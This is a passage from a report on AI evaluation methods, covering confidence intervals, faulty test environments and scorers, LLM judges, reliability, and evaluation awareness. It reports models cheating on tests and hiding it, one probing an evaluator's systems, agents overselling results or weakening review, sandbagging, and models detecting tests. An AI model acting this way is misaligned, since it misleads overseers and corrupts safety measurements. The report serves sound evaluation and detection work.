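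Keller and colleagues applied such models to 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, compares the methods on GPQA-Diamond. The methods produced similar accuracies but different intervals. For generalized accuracy, the intervals were widest with the simple average, narrower with an average of several trials per question, and narrowest with the mixed model. For benchmark accuracy, the simple average's intervals were much too wide because they included uncertainty from the choice of questions, even though the benchmark's questions are fixed.

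Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. So one model can be reliably better on those 198 questions even when there isn't good evidence that it is better at similar science questions.

The mixed models also showed that GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 AI models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels had little to do with which questions the models found difficult. On BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were valid. Compared with the argument questions, their results on the table problems varied less between runs of the same question but more between questions. Extra runs would therefore reduce uncertainty more for the arguments, and extra questions would reduce it more for the tables.

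Mixed models require more assumptions, and mistakes in them are easy to miss. Mandujano Reyes first fitted one that grouped the MMLU-Pro questions by subject but left out the individual questions. The software reported no problem and gave a standard error of 1.57 points for the gaps between AI models. Adding the missing term lowered this to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from ordinary pairing. In a separate simulation, the software estimated zero clustering in data that Mandujano Reyes had generated with clustering.

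### The dispute over methods

Miller recommends the normal approximation, the method behind the first intervals for A and B, for any test with many questions. Wang accepts it above about 100 questions. Bowyer and colleagues reply that evaluators can't know in advance how many questions are enough, and that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse on large tests. They favour Bayesian methods for anything more complicated than a single score. In their simulations of small tests with grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that allowed for the groups produced intervals with the right coverage.

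Arawjo ran further simulations and reached a different conclusion about pairs of models. With fewer than 100 items, the Bonett–Price method had better worst-case coverage, gave fewer false alarms, and ran much faster than the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues. The conclusions differ partly because Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage averaged over many possible accuracies, while Arawjo also looked at the cases where each method did worst. An evaluator whose result could block a release has reason to care about the worst case.

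The case for more elaborate models is strongest for expensive agent tests, where a single task can cost hundreds of dollars. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from UK AISI, proposes hierarchical Bayesian models for tests with fewer than 20 results each. These models use partial pooling, which means each estimate is informed by related ones, so a low score on one reasoning test slightly lowers the estimate for another.

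*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses five attempts per task to predict reliability over 60 attempts. Five attempts can be misleading, because an agent that succeeds 95% of the time has a 77% chance of succeeding five times in a row, which makes it look perfect, but only a 5% chance of succeeding 60 times in a row. Pooling all the tasks to estimate the spread of their success rates cut the average error from 13.65 points to 1.42 on GPQA, and from 12.90 to 4.84 on a set of 30 tasks. For reliability over five attempts or fewer, the raw averages did better on two of the three datasets.

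Pooling requires the evaluator to choose starting assumptions and run a series of checks on the fit, which Luettgau and colleagues rate as demanding. It may also change the results little. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* summary reports that when the institute compared two AI models across several subject areas, the differences were similar to those from ordinary t-tests. Mandujano Reyes explains that this is expected in simple cases, because a correctly specified mixed model reproduces Miller's paired formula when two AI models answer one shared set of questions.

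The evidence supports a fairly simple division of labour:

| Situation | Method that suffices |
|---|---|
| One score, several hundred independent questions, result well away from 0% and 100% | Normal approximation |
| One score, fewer questions or an extreme result | Wilson or simple Bayesian interval |
| Two models, same questions | Paired normal interval, or Bonett–Price below about 100 questions |
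| Questions in many groups | Clustered standard errors |
| Questions in few groups | Bayesian model of the groups, or a correlation from earlier results |
| Many models, subjects and repeated runs, with little data on each | Mixed or hierarchical Bayesian model, with checks of its fit |

For A and B, the Bonett–Price interval runs from −1.3 to 9.2 points, almost the same as the paired normal interval, so the choice between them hardly matters. A simple Bayesian calculation that starts by assuming either model is equally likely to be better gives a probability of about 93% that A is better. A buyer who would pay the same for either model could reasonably choose A on those odds, but a developer who wants to announce that A beats B should first write another 480 questions.

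## Checking the scores for faults and shortcuts

The margins of error for models A and B account for chance variation in the questions and runs, but not for faults in the test. If model A's search of the rulebook had failed on ten of the 200 questions, its score of 78% could be up to five points too low, but its margin of error would still be 5.7 points. Evaluators find such faults by looking at what the model did.

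### The order of checks

The Network's guidance treats debugging as work that runs alongside the evaluation. The agency could follow its advice in this order:

1. **Run a few questions.** Ten are enough to show whether the tools work and the logs are complete. The agency then alternates small and larger runs until the setup is sound.
2. **Compare with published scores.** Nobody has published scores on the agency's own questions, so it runs a public benchmark through the same service. A score far below the developer's suggests a fault such as a badly configured host.
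3. **Read transcripts.** The agency starts with failures and surprises, such as a wrong answer to an easy question or a right answer after suspiciously few steps. It also reads some ordinary successes.
4. **Scan the rest automatically** for the problems that the reading turned up.
5. **Have people check the scanner** on a sample of transcripts.
6. **Decide** whether to correct the scores, rerun the affected questions or discard them, and record the reason.

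### A broken test environment

An agent usually works on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the evaluator sets up and isolates from other systems. If something on that machine is broken, the agent may fail a task it could otherwise do. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Network met this problem in its third joint exercise. UK AISI led the cybersecurity strand, which was meant to improve testing methods rather than to rank models.

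Teams from the United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia tested two open models, E and F, on tasks in which an agent searches for a hidden string of text. They used 40 professional-level tasks from Cybench and 79 from InterCode, which proved much easier. In the baseline runs, each model made ten attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt and tools for running commands and Python code. The teams then varied the temperature, token limit, tools and prompt one at a time. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse the results.

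The two alternative prompts, which asked for more explicit reasoning, did not raise the average scores. On InterCode, Model E's score fell from 67.5% to 62.0% with one and 62.8% with the other, and Model F's fell from 56.5% to 55.6% and 50.8%. In a statistical model covering both benchmarks and all the variations, the prompt had no significant effect. Doubling the token limit added almost no successes. Higher temperatures lowered Model E's success rate but not Model F's, although the report's closing list of findings swaps the two models.

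On one InterCode task, all 20 attempts failed because the agent could not download a file. Its virtual machine could not find the website, though the analysts opened the same file in an ordinary browser. On another task, four of ten attempts failed because the instructions called a file `encrypt.txt` when its name was `encrypt.py`.

The analysts searched the InterCode transcripts for phrases such as "Service unavailable" and "Timeout" to see how common such faults were. They found signs of a fault in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. At the success rates from the prompt comparison, that would be about 17% of all Model F's attempts and 4% of Model E's. If all of those attempts would otherwise have succeeded, Model F would have finished slightly ahead of Model E instead of 11 points behind. This is an extreme assumption. A matching phrase doesn't prove that the fault caused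 the failure, and Seah and colleagues note that the agents could still have solved these tasks in other ways. But the faults may partly explain why Model F ranked below Model E.

A separate scan by a language model found failed internet connections in almost all of the roughly 40 "hard" tasks and very few of the easy ones. The analysts classed a task as hard if fewer than half of the attempts succeeded, so the failed connections may be part of the reason these tasks were hard. Seah and colleagues advise evaluators to verify that every task can be solved, which they could do by running a known solution on the same machine.

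### A wrong scorer

A model can also do a task correctly and receive the wrong score. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from several evaluators. A scoring bug in METR's HCAST tasks caused Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance to be underestimated by 16%. CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results, accepted too narrow a range of numbers and underestimated Claude Opus 4.5's performance by 17%.

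Kirgis and colleagues used τ-Bench Airline for their own case study. In this benchmark, a model acts as an airline's customer service agent. It talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings, and must follow a written policy. The researchers examined runs by 13 models, with help from two language models, and then checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

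Removing the 25 faulty tasks raised the average share of tasks that a model completed in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. The two averages imply that models had passed only about 1.6% of the faulty tasks, so removing them was almost certain to double the score. Because the review covered only failed runs, it could find correct work that the scorer had rejected but not wrong work that the scorer had accepted, so the 40.0% may be somewhat too high.

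### Refusals counted as inability

A model that declines a task gets the same score as one that tries and fails. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 cybersecurity tasks. About 30% of the transcripts from one model, B4, were roughly 800 messages long. In these, 95% of the model's messages were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". UK AISI concluded that it could not tell whether B4 could solve the tasks it had refused.

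UK AISI first noticed the refusals while reading a sample of failed attempts, and a chart of transcript lengths then helped it see how common they were. Other models stopped working without openly refusing, for example by declaring the task impossible or telling the user what to do next. These cases are harder to distinguish from real failures.

Whether a refusal should lower the score depends on what the test is meant to measure. If the agency's chatbot refuses to answer an ordinary question about housing benefit, the claimant gets no help, so the agency should count the refusal as a failure. In a test of what a model could do for an attacker, a refusal is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the attacker may find a way around it.

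### Scores earned without doing the task

Shortcuts raise scores, whereas the faults described so far mostly lower them. Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched CAISI's past transcripts for cheating. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator has implemented it. In "solution contamination", the model finds information that gives away the answer, for example on the internet. In "grader gaming", it satisfies the scoring software without doing the intended task.

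Successful cheating was rare on most of the benchmarks. It occurred in at least 0.3% of logs on Cybench. On SWE-bench Verified, it occurred through contamination in at least 0.1% of logs and through grader gaming in at least 0.2%. The rate was at least 4.8% on an internal test of exploiting known software flaws, because some agents crashed the target instead of using the intended flaw.

Under this definition, an evaluator doesn't have to decide whether the model knew it was breaking a rule. CAISI's *Background* to the study explains that an unintended solution undermines the measurement either way. Such a solution can also make comparisons between models unfair, since a model that follows the spirit of the instructions may score lower than one that doesn't.

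More recent tests suggest that attempts to cheat are common. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model it examined tried to cheat in some cyber tests. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. UK AISI therefore reads transcripts by hand for all its published capability results, and it knows of no successful cheating in them. A broken environment can lead to attempted shortcuts as well as failures. In one case, a configuration error made the task impossible, and the model tried to get into UK AISI's own evaluation systems, which set off a security alert.

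### Scanning thousands of transcripts

Nobody can read 6,390 long transcripts closely, so evaluators use scanners, which are programs or language models that search transcripts for a particular pattern. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a method based on practice at UK AISI, CAISI, METR and elsewhere. Evaluators define the purpose, organise the logs, explore them, narrow the question, build a scanner, validate it and then use the results.

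Their worked example began with unexpectedly low scores on Cybench. They read some of the transcripts and found refusals, so they searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous". The search missed many refusals because models worded them in different ways. They then had a language model classify each transcript as showing no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal or persistent refusal. At first this model sometimes carried on with the hacking task instead of classifying the transcript, and they had to rewrite its instructions.

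The scanner's categories matched a researcher's labels on 99.0% of 400 transcripts. Dubois and colleagues then widened the definition of indirect refusal and compared the scanner with the same labels again. A fresh set of labelled transcripts, which Kirgis and colleagues recommend, would have been a stricter test of the final version.

Scanners do worse when the question needs more judgement. On τ-Bench Airline, GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 tasks that Kirgis and colleagues considered faulty but also flagged 12 sound ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 and wrongly flagged nine. The human labels are also open to dispute, since an earlier manual review by Amazon researchers agreed with Kirgis and colleagues on only 41 of the 50 tasks.

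False alarms matter less if a person reviews every flag. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with an oversensitive scanner, because reviewers can dismiss false alarms but will never see the cases the scanner misses. CAISI found that scanners became more reliable when given each task's intended solution. It also combines the verdicts of several models. *Transect* (2026) describes software that helps reviewers by linking each finding to the passage in the transcript that supports it.

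Transcripts are better evidence for some faults than for others. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) rates transcript analysis as a possible primary method for finding exploitable shortcuts, but recommends combining it with other methods for some other flaws.

One objection to scanners is that they need to be evaluated too, and that the money might be better spent on more test items. Kirgis and colleagues reply that spotting a specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out a task of a thousand steps, and that evaluators learn more from reading a few logs closely than from extra runs. The reply is convincing for faults like the misnamed file, which would have kept causing failures however many runs were added.

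### Correct, rerun or discard

The right remedy depends on whether the model's answers are still usable:

| What the agency finds | What it does for both models |
|---|---|
| Sound answers with wrong marks | Corrects the scores by marking the stored answers again |
| A search tool that failed during some questions | Repairs it and reruns those questions |
| Reference answers that the chatbot could reach | Removes them and reruns the test |
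| A question with no right answer | Discards it |

The agency should rerun every question that the fault affected, including those the model got right. If it reran only the failures, it would also give the model a second attempt at questions it had failed by chance.

CAISI suggests discarding attempts that involve cheating if they are rare and automatically scoring them as failures if they are common. The choice changes the score. If a model succeeds in 40 of 100 attempts but five of those successes used shortcuts, discarding the five gives 35 out of 95, or 36.8%, while counting them as failures gives 35%. To close loopholes, CAISI also now runs coding tests offline and limits internet access in cyber tests to software installation and approved sites.

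### Checking an LLM judge against people

An LLM judge needs the same kind of check as a scanner, because its mistakes directly affect the score. Suppose the agency wants a judge to mark 1,000 chatbot answers. It first has caseworkers mark a sample using the same marking guide. Dubois and colleagues advise hiding the judge's verdicts from people while they label. In the other strand of the third joint exercise, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, the human markers could consult the judges' verdicts, which may have made them agree with the judges more often.

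The agency then calculates the share of good answers that the judge passes and the share of bad answers that it catches. Overall agreement with the caseworkers can be high even when the judge is useless. If 90% of answers are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with the caseworkers 90% of the time but catches no errors. The agency has to repeat the check if it changes the judge's model or instructions.

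With these two rates, the agency can correct the judge's score. Suppose the judge passes 80% of the answers, recognises 95% of good ones and catches 70% of bad ones, which means it wrongly passes the other 30%. If *p* is the true share of good answers, then

$$0.80 = 0.95p + 0.30(1-p)$$

and therefore

$$p = \frac{0.80 - 0.30}{0.95 - 0.30} \approx 0.77$$

The corrected pass rate is about 77%. Of 1,000 answers, about 769 are good and 231 are bad. The judge passes 731 of the good ones and 69 of the bad ones, or 800 in total.

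The correction depends on how accurately the two rates are estimated. If the judge really catches 60% of bad answers, the corrected figure is 73%, and if it catches 80%, the figure is 80%. If the caseworkers' sample contained 100 good answers and 50 bad ones, uncertainty in the two rates would add a 95% margin of about 7 points, more than twice the size of the correction. The Network also mentions prediction-powered inference, which in its simplest form adjusts the judge's average over all the answers by the average gap between human and judge marks on a random sample.

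### When the judge's errors differ between groups

The formula assumes that the judge's rates of recognising good answers and catching bad ones are the same for every group of answers. Suppose the judge recognises 95% of good answers in every group, but catches 90% of bad answers about payment rates and only 50% of bad answers about eligibility. A validation sample with equal numbers of bad answers from each group would show the judge catching 70% of bad answers on average.

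Now suppose two chatbots each answer 500 questions of each kind, and each gets 77.5% right overall:

| | Chatbot X | Chatbot Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on payment rates | 95% | 60% |
| Correct on eligibility | 60% | 95% |
| True score | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Share that the judge passes | 83.9% | 76.9% |
| Score after the correction | 82.9% | 72.1% |

The correction leaves two equally good chatbots almost 11 points apart. X makes most of its mistakes where the judge is weak, so the average rate of 70% overstates the share of X's mistakes that the judge caught. It understates the share for Y. Extra labels won't help if the agency keeps pooling the two groups, because they only make the average more precise.

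In the strand on fraud and leaks, one judge disagreed with human markers on 16% of English fraud tasks and 34% of English leakage tasks, and the rates also varied by language. Dubois and colleagues warn that judges can favour longer answers, or answers from models similar to themselves, so error rates may also differ between the models an evaluator wants to compare.

The agency can avoid the problem by measuring the judge's rates and correcting the scores separately for each group, which in this example recovers the true 95% and 60%. This requires enough human labels in every group, especially where the judge is weak. On eligibility questions, the formula divides by 0.45 instead of 0.65, which more than doubles any error in the judge's pass rate. It may be better for the caseworkers to mark those answers themselves.

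## Judging whether results hold outside the test

Even after correcting every mark, the agency knows only how the chatbot answered 200 past questions under test conditions. Next month's claimants will use it under different conditions. The result has external validity if it also holds for them, which depends on which conditions change and how much each change affects the chatbot. A test can measure the right construct and still poorly predict how the chatbot will perform in use if, for example, the rulebook search never fails during the test but often fails on busy mornings.

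### Writing down the differences

For the benefits chatbot, the list might look like this:

| What differs | In the test | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Questions from last year's records | Questions about a rule that changed last week |
| Users | Wording that staff have tidied | Hurried messages with facts missing |
| Tools | A fixed copy of the rulebook | A live search that sometimes fails |
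| Stakes | A wrong answer lowers a score | A wrong answer may cost someone the rent |
| Scoring | A caseworker compares the answer with a reference | A claimant has to understand the answer and act on it |
| Length | One question and one reply | A conversation of ten or more messages |
| Awareness | The model may notice that it is in a test | The model has less reason to suspect one |

The agency can't test all seven, but it can find out which ones matter most:

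1. For each difference, it writes down whether use is likely to be harder or easier than the test, and why.
2. It marks the differences that could reverse its decision. If the chatbot scores 91% against a requirement of 90%, almost any loss could do so. If it scores 98%, few could.
3. It changes one of these conditions at a time and runs the same questions both ways.
4. Where it can't imitate a condition, it limits its claim. A test of single questions doesn't support a claim about long conversations.
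5. It runs a pilot in which caseworkers check each answer before the claimant sees it, and compares the results with its predictions.

Suppose the chatbot answers 182 of the 200 tidied questions correctly, or 91%. The agency then runs the same questions in the claimants' original wording, and the chatbot gets 170 right, or 85%. It answers 16 questions correctly only in the tidied version and 4 only in the original. The drop is 6 percentage points, with a paired 95% interval from 1.7 to 10.3. The chatbot seemed to pass but now fails, and the agency knows that the wording is responsible because nothing else changed.

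### Code that passes its tests but not a review

In software work, the biggest difference between test and use is often the scoring. SWE-bench Verified scores a repair only by whether it passes hidden tests. The maintainers of a real project, who decide which changes to merge, also care whether other people can read the code and whether it alters anything nobody asked to change.

Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark that tries to score code changes as maintainers would. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The model receives a project's code and one reported problem. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark grades the model's change against hidden tests and against a maintainer's written criteria, which cover correct behaviour, damage to existing features, clean style and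 the project's conventions.

When FrontierCode came out in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score on its hardest subset, at 13.4%. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) concludes that maintainers would reject the other 86.6% of its changes. That goes further than the evidence, because the score comes from applying written criteria, and a maintainer reviewing the actual change might be more or less strict. Maintainers also reject changes written by people, so the figure needs a human baseline.

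Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. The best score in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) was 49.1%, by Claude Fable 5.2. Comparing this with the 13.4% from five months earlier does not measure progress, because the two scores come from different versions of the benchmark and the earlier score covers only the hardest tasks.

Subtracting a FrontierCode score from a SWE-bench score doesn't show how much passing code is unfit to merge, because the FrontierCode tasks are harder as well as more strictly marked. A fairer comparison would take one set of changes and count how many pass the hidden tests, then how many of those also meet the maintainers' criteria. FrontierCode's grading makes this possible because it applies both checks to every change.

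### Tasks that are too long or too open to score easily

Task length creates a different problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed 50% of the time. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

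Timing skilled people on each task is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks.

Task lengths are uncertain because each task had few human attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for this uncertainty. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of the exact length of job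 a manager can hand over to them.

More basically, much valuable work has no answer key. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are a reason not to assume that a model with a 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks can do 27 hours of research planning. They don't show a fixed limit, since Kinniment and colleagues report progress on tasks that are hard to score.

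### What an accuracy score hides about reliability

An agent's average score also doesn't measure how predictable the agent is. Suppose two agents attempt each task in a set five times, and each agent succeeds in 70% of its attempts. One always fails on the same 30% of tasks and always succeeds on the rest, while the other has an independent 70% chance of success on every attempt.

| | Fixed failures | Random failures |
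|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Tasks that succeed in all five runs | 70% | 0.7⁵ ≈ 17% |
| Tasks that fail in all five runs | 30% | 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.2% |

If an agent fails on the same tasks every time, an agency using it could look for what those tasks have in common and send similar cases to staff. If the failures change from run to run, the agency would have no group of cases it could safely leave to the agent. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) uses this contrast to argue that evaluators should always run each task several times and report how much its results vary.

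The comment draws on a study of 14 models and over 500 benchmark runs. In the later conference version, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cover 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 26 tasks from τ-bench's airline service desk that an earlier review had found sound. They divide reliability into four dimensions, following practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

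| Dimension | How they tested it | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Five runs of every task | Low for all models. Agents tended to repeat the same types of action in a different order |
| Robustness | Reworded instructions, changed data formats, and tool faults with a probability of 20% | Most models coped with faults and new formats, but rewording still threw many of them off |
| Predictability | Agents rated their own confidence after each task | Confidence now matches average success better. On GAIA, agents have not become noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures |
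| Safety | A language model searched transcripts for broken rules and rated the harm | Recent models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy improved much more than overall reliability, which rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues calculate overall reliability by averaging the first three dimensions. They keep safety separate because an average would hide a rare but disastrous failure.

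Their measure of consistent outcomes is

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$$

where *T* is the number of tasks and $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of runs in which task *t* succeeded. The agent with fixed failures scores 1. With unlimited runs, the agent with random failures would score (2 × 0.7 − 1)² = 0.16. With only five runs it would average about 0.33, since some tasks succeed every time by luck, so a short test makes an erratic agent look steadier than it is.

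An agent that fails every task also gets a consistency score of 1, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy. One of the study's more surprising findings is that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. But a small model that consistently fails the hard tasks would also get a good consistency score.

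The study used only two benchmarks, with a single scaffold for each, which is a narrow basis for claims about agents in general. A buyer can still use it to ask whether an agent succeeds often enough for the intended use. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a good assistant to a caseworker who checks its drafts, but unacceptable if it sends decisions straight to claimants.

### Testing systems and working in the open world

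Results like these apply to a model in a particular scaffold, which is one reason evaluators are moving from testing models to testing systems. According to UK AISI's summary, Singapore AISI's paper on the subject recommends realistic tests and scoring that combines rules, language models and people. It also recommends measuring both the result and how the system reached it.

The benefits chatbot shows why both are necessary. It might read last year's rulebook and still give the right payment rate, because that rate had not changed. A test of answers would count this as a success, but the next claimant might ask about a rate that did change. The agency could use a fixed rule to check which edition the chatbot opened, an LLM judge to check whether the reply was clear, and caseworkers to mark difficult cases.

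An open-world evaluation goes further by giving the system a long task in a real setting. The agency might give an agent a week to clear a backlog of real enquiries, with a caseworker approving each reply. The agent would meet contradictory letters, broken links, people who change their story and other problems, including some that no test writer would have thought of.

This test can't be repeated, because once the agent has cleared the backlog, nobody can give a second agent the same week of work. With only one run, nobody can tell skill from luck, and the caseworkers' interventions also affect the result. The agency can still let an auditor check its account of that week by keeping the transcripts, recording every intervention and saving a copy of the rulebook. For comparisons between models, Rabanser and colleagues propose benchmarks that generate new variants of each task by renaming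 data fields, reordering responses or introducing faults. These imitate some of the disorder of real use under conditions that another team can recreate.

Evaluators can also study work that users have already done. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used language models to judge 8,600 real coding sessions. In one session, an agent announced that it had finished converting a project's tests, although it had deleted one it couldn't convert. In a public collection of sessions, about 1.8% contained severe cases of overselling, such as false claims of success, and 1.9% contained severe cases of agents weakening the review of their work without permission. In sessions from Zhang's organisation, Transluce, the rates were 0.1% and 0.0%. Even results from real use may therefore not carry over to another group of users. Evaluators also can't use the data to rank models,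 because different models worked on different, non-random sets of tasks.

### How evaluators detect awareness of a test

Real sessions also avoid evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model, during a test of finding obscure information on the web, worked out which benchmark it was facing and decrypted the answers. Awareness can also lower a capability score. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* warns of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms to seem less dangerous.

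The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count the transcripts in which a model writes that it may be in a test. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 10–15% of behavioural audits, up from 1–3% for earlier models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reports that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American models within months.

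Counting written remarks misses test awareness that a model doesn't mention, so some developers also examine the model's internal activity. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with tools for doing this review each audit transcript, and a judge score the evidence from 1 to 10. 43% of the transcripts scored at least 6, meaning that internal signs of test awareness were connected to a choice the model made. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says little about whether those choices became safer or less safe, or by how much.

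Researchers can also check whether a model is able to distinguish a test from real use, which is different from whether it tends to do so. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), at UK AISI, examined both in four models and also tested whether the models would sabotage safety research.

### What awareness does to safety results

A common concern is that models behave better when they notice a test. Bharadwaj summarises research by the interpretability company Goodfire and UK AISI which found that open-weight models' remarks about being tested are associated with inflated safety results. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports a gap in the opposite direction at OpenAI. It compares the company's safety tests with similar decisions in production (real use). In the tests, an agent working on a long task meets a warning, restriction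 or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests than in production.

Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the true objective or a false one shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective in their reasoning. For example, a model that believes a test is about persistence might push past a warning that it should obey.

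A small experiment on another company's model seems to contradict this. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to take a shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Fable 5.2 may react more strongly than OpenAI's models, but the line also hinted at the objective by mentioning behaviour, so the two findings may be compatible. peralice spent only a couple of days on the work and compared the models in one environment.

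A safety score can err in either direction, and the share of transcripts in which the model shows awareness of being tested doesn't measure the size of the error. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 of 1,000 test transcripts, or 2%, and that 400 transcripts show awareness and contain no misbehaviour. The rate in the other 600 is 3.3%. That may not be the rate in real use, because the scenarios the model recognised as tests may have differed in other ways, such as offering a more extreme temptation. Only an experiment that changes the model's belief about being tested and keeps the scenario the same can separate the effect of awareness from that of the scenario.

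### Remedies for evaluation awareness

The obvious remedy is to make the test more realistic. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), which summarises a December report in The Decoder, notes that inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal to a model that it is being tested. Realism is easier for the benefits agency than for someone simulating a cyberattack, because the agency's questions come from real claimants. It can send them through the live chatbot's interface, with nothing in the prompt to mark them as test items.

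Developers can also suppress the internal signal directly. Ivanov quotes an Anthropic report in which researchers inhibited one internal pattern associated with testing. The model then mentioned tests less often, and its rate of misaligned behaviour rose moderately. Random changes of the same kind had much smaller effects, which makes it less likely that the researchers had merely disrupted the model. But inhibiting other patterns linked to awareness did little, so the method depends on finding the right one. Outside evaluators can't use it without access to the model's internals.

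Outside evaluators can run each scenario several times with different statements about its purpose, as Hsu and Arnesen did. If the scores barely change, they are less likely to depend on what the model believes about the test. If they change a lot, the evaluators should report the range.

OpenAI has begun tracking the gap between tests and production. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the company also monitors models during training and internal use and has auditing agents search for misbehaviour. Records of real use are the most direct check on a safety score, but they contain few examples of the rare, serious situations that safety tests imitate, and records of public use don't exist until a model is released.

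## Testing across languages and cultures

Language is another condition that can differ between a test and real use. If the agency tests its chatbot only in English, it learns little about the answers claimants will get in Polish or Arabic. The chatbot may misread their questions, draw on less information in their languages, or follow its safety rules less reliably.

### Planning the test

Suppose the agency wants to offer the chatbot to everyone it serves. Its plan could look like this, with invented figures:

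1. It chooses languages according to who will use the service. Its records show that 87% of enquiries come in English, 7% in Polish, 4% in Arabic and 2% in Somali. It also counts requests for interpreters, since people who expect no help in their own language may never write in.
2. For each language, it decides whether to translate its English questions, adapt them or write new ones.
3. Native speakers check every item. They look for wording that no claimant would use and for reference answers that no longer fit the question.
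4. Caseworkers who read the language mark a sample of answers, and the agency compares their marks with the LLM judge's. It repeats this for every language.
5. It reports a separate score for each language, with the number of questions, the margin of error and how often the markers disagreed.

Much of this matches the advice in the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an association of leading AI developers. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The brief adds that reviewers of specialised items need to know the subject as well as the language. A fluent Somali speaker who doesn't know the benefits rules could approve a well-written wrong answer.

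The second step involves a trade-off between comparing languages and fitting the test to its users:

| Source of the items | Main advantage | Main weakness | Possible use in the benefits test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Every language gets the same questions | Stilted wording, and topics chosen for English speakers | Payment rates and deadlines |
| Adaptation | Names, places and customs suit the users | The items are no longer identical | Questions that describe a household |
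| Local writing | The items cover what these users really ask | No exact counterpart in English | Residence permits, drawn from enquiries in Arabic |

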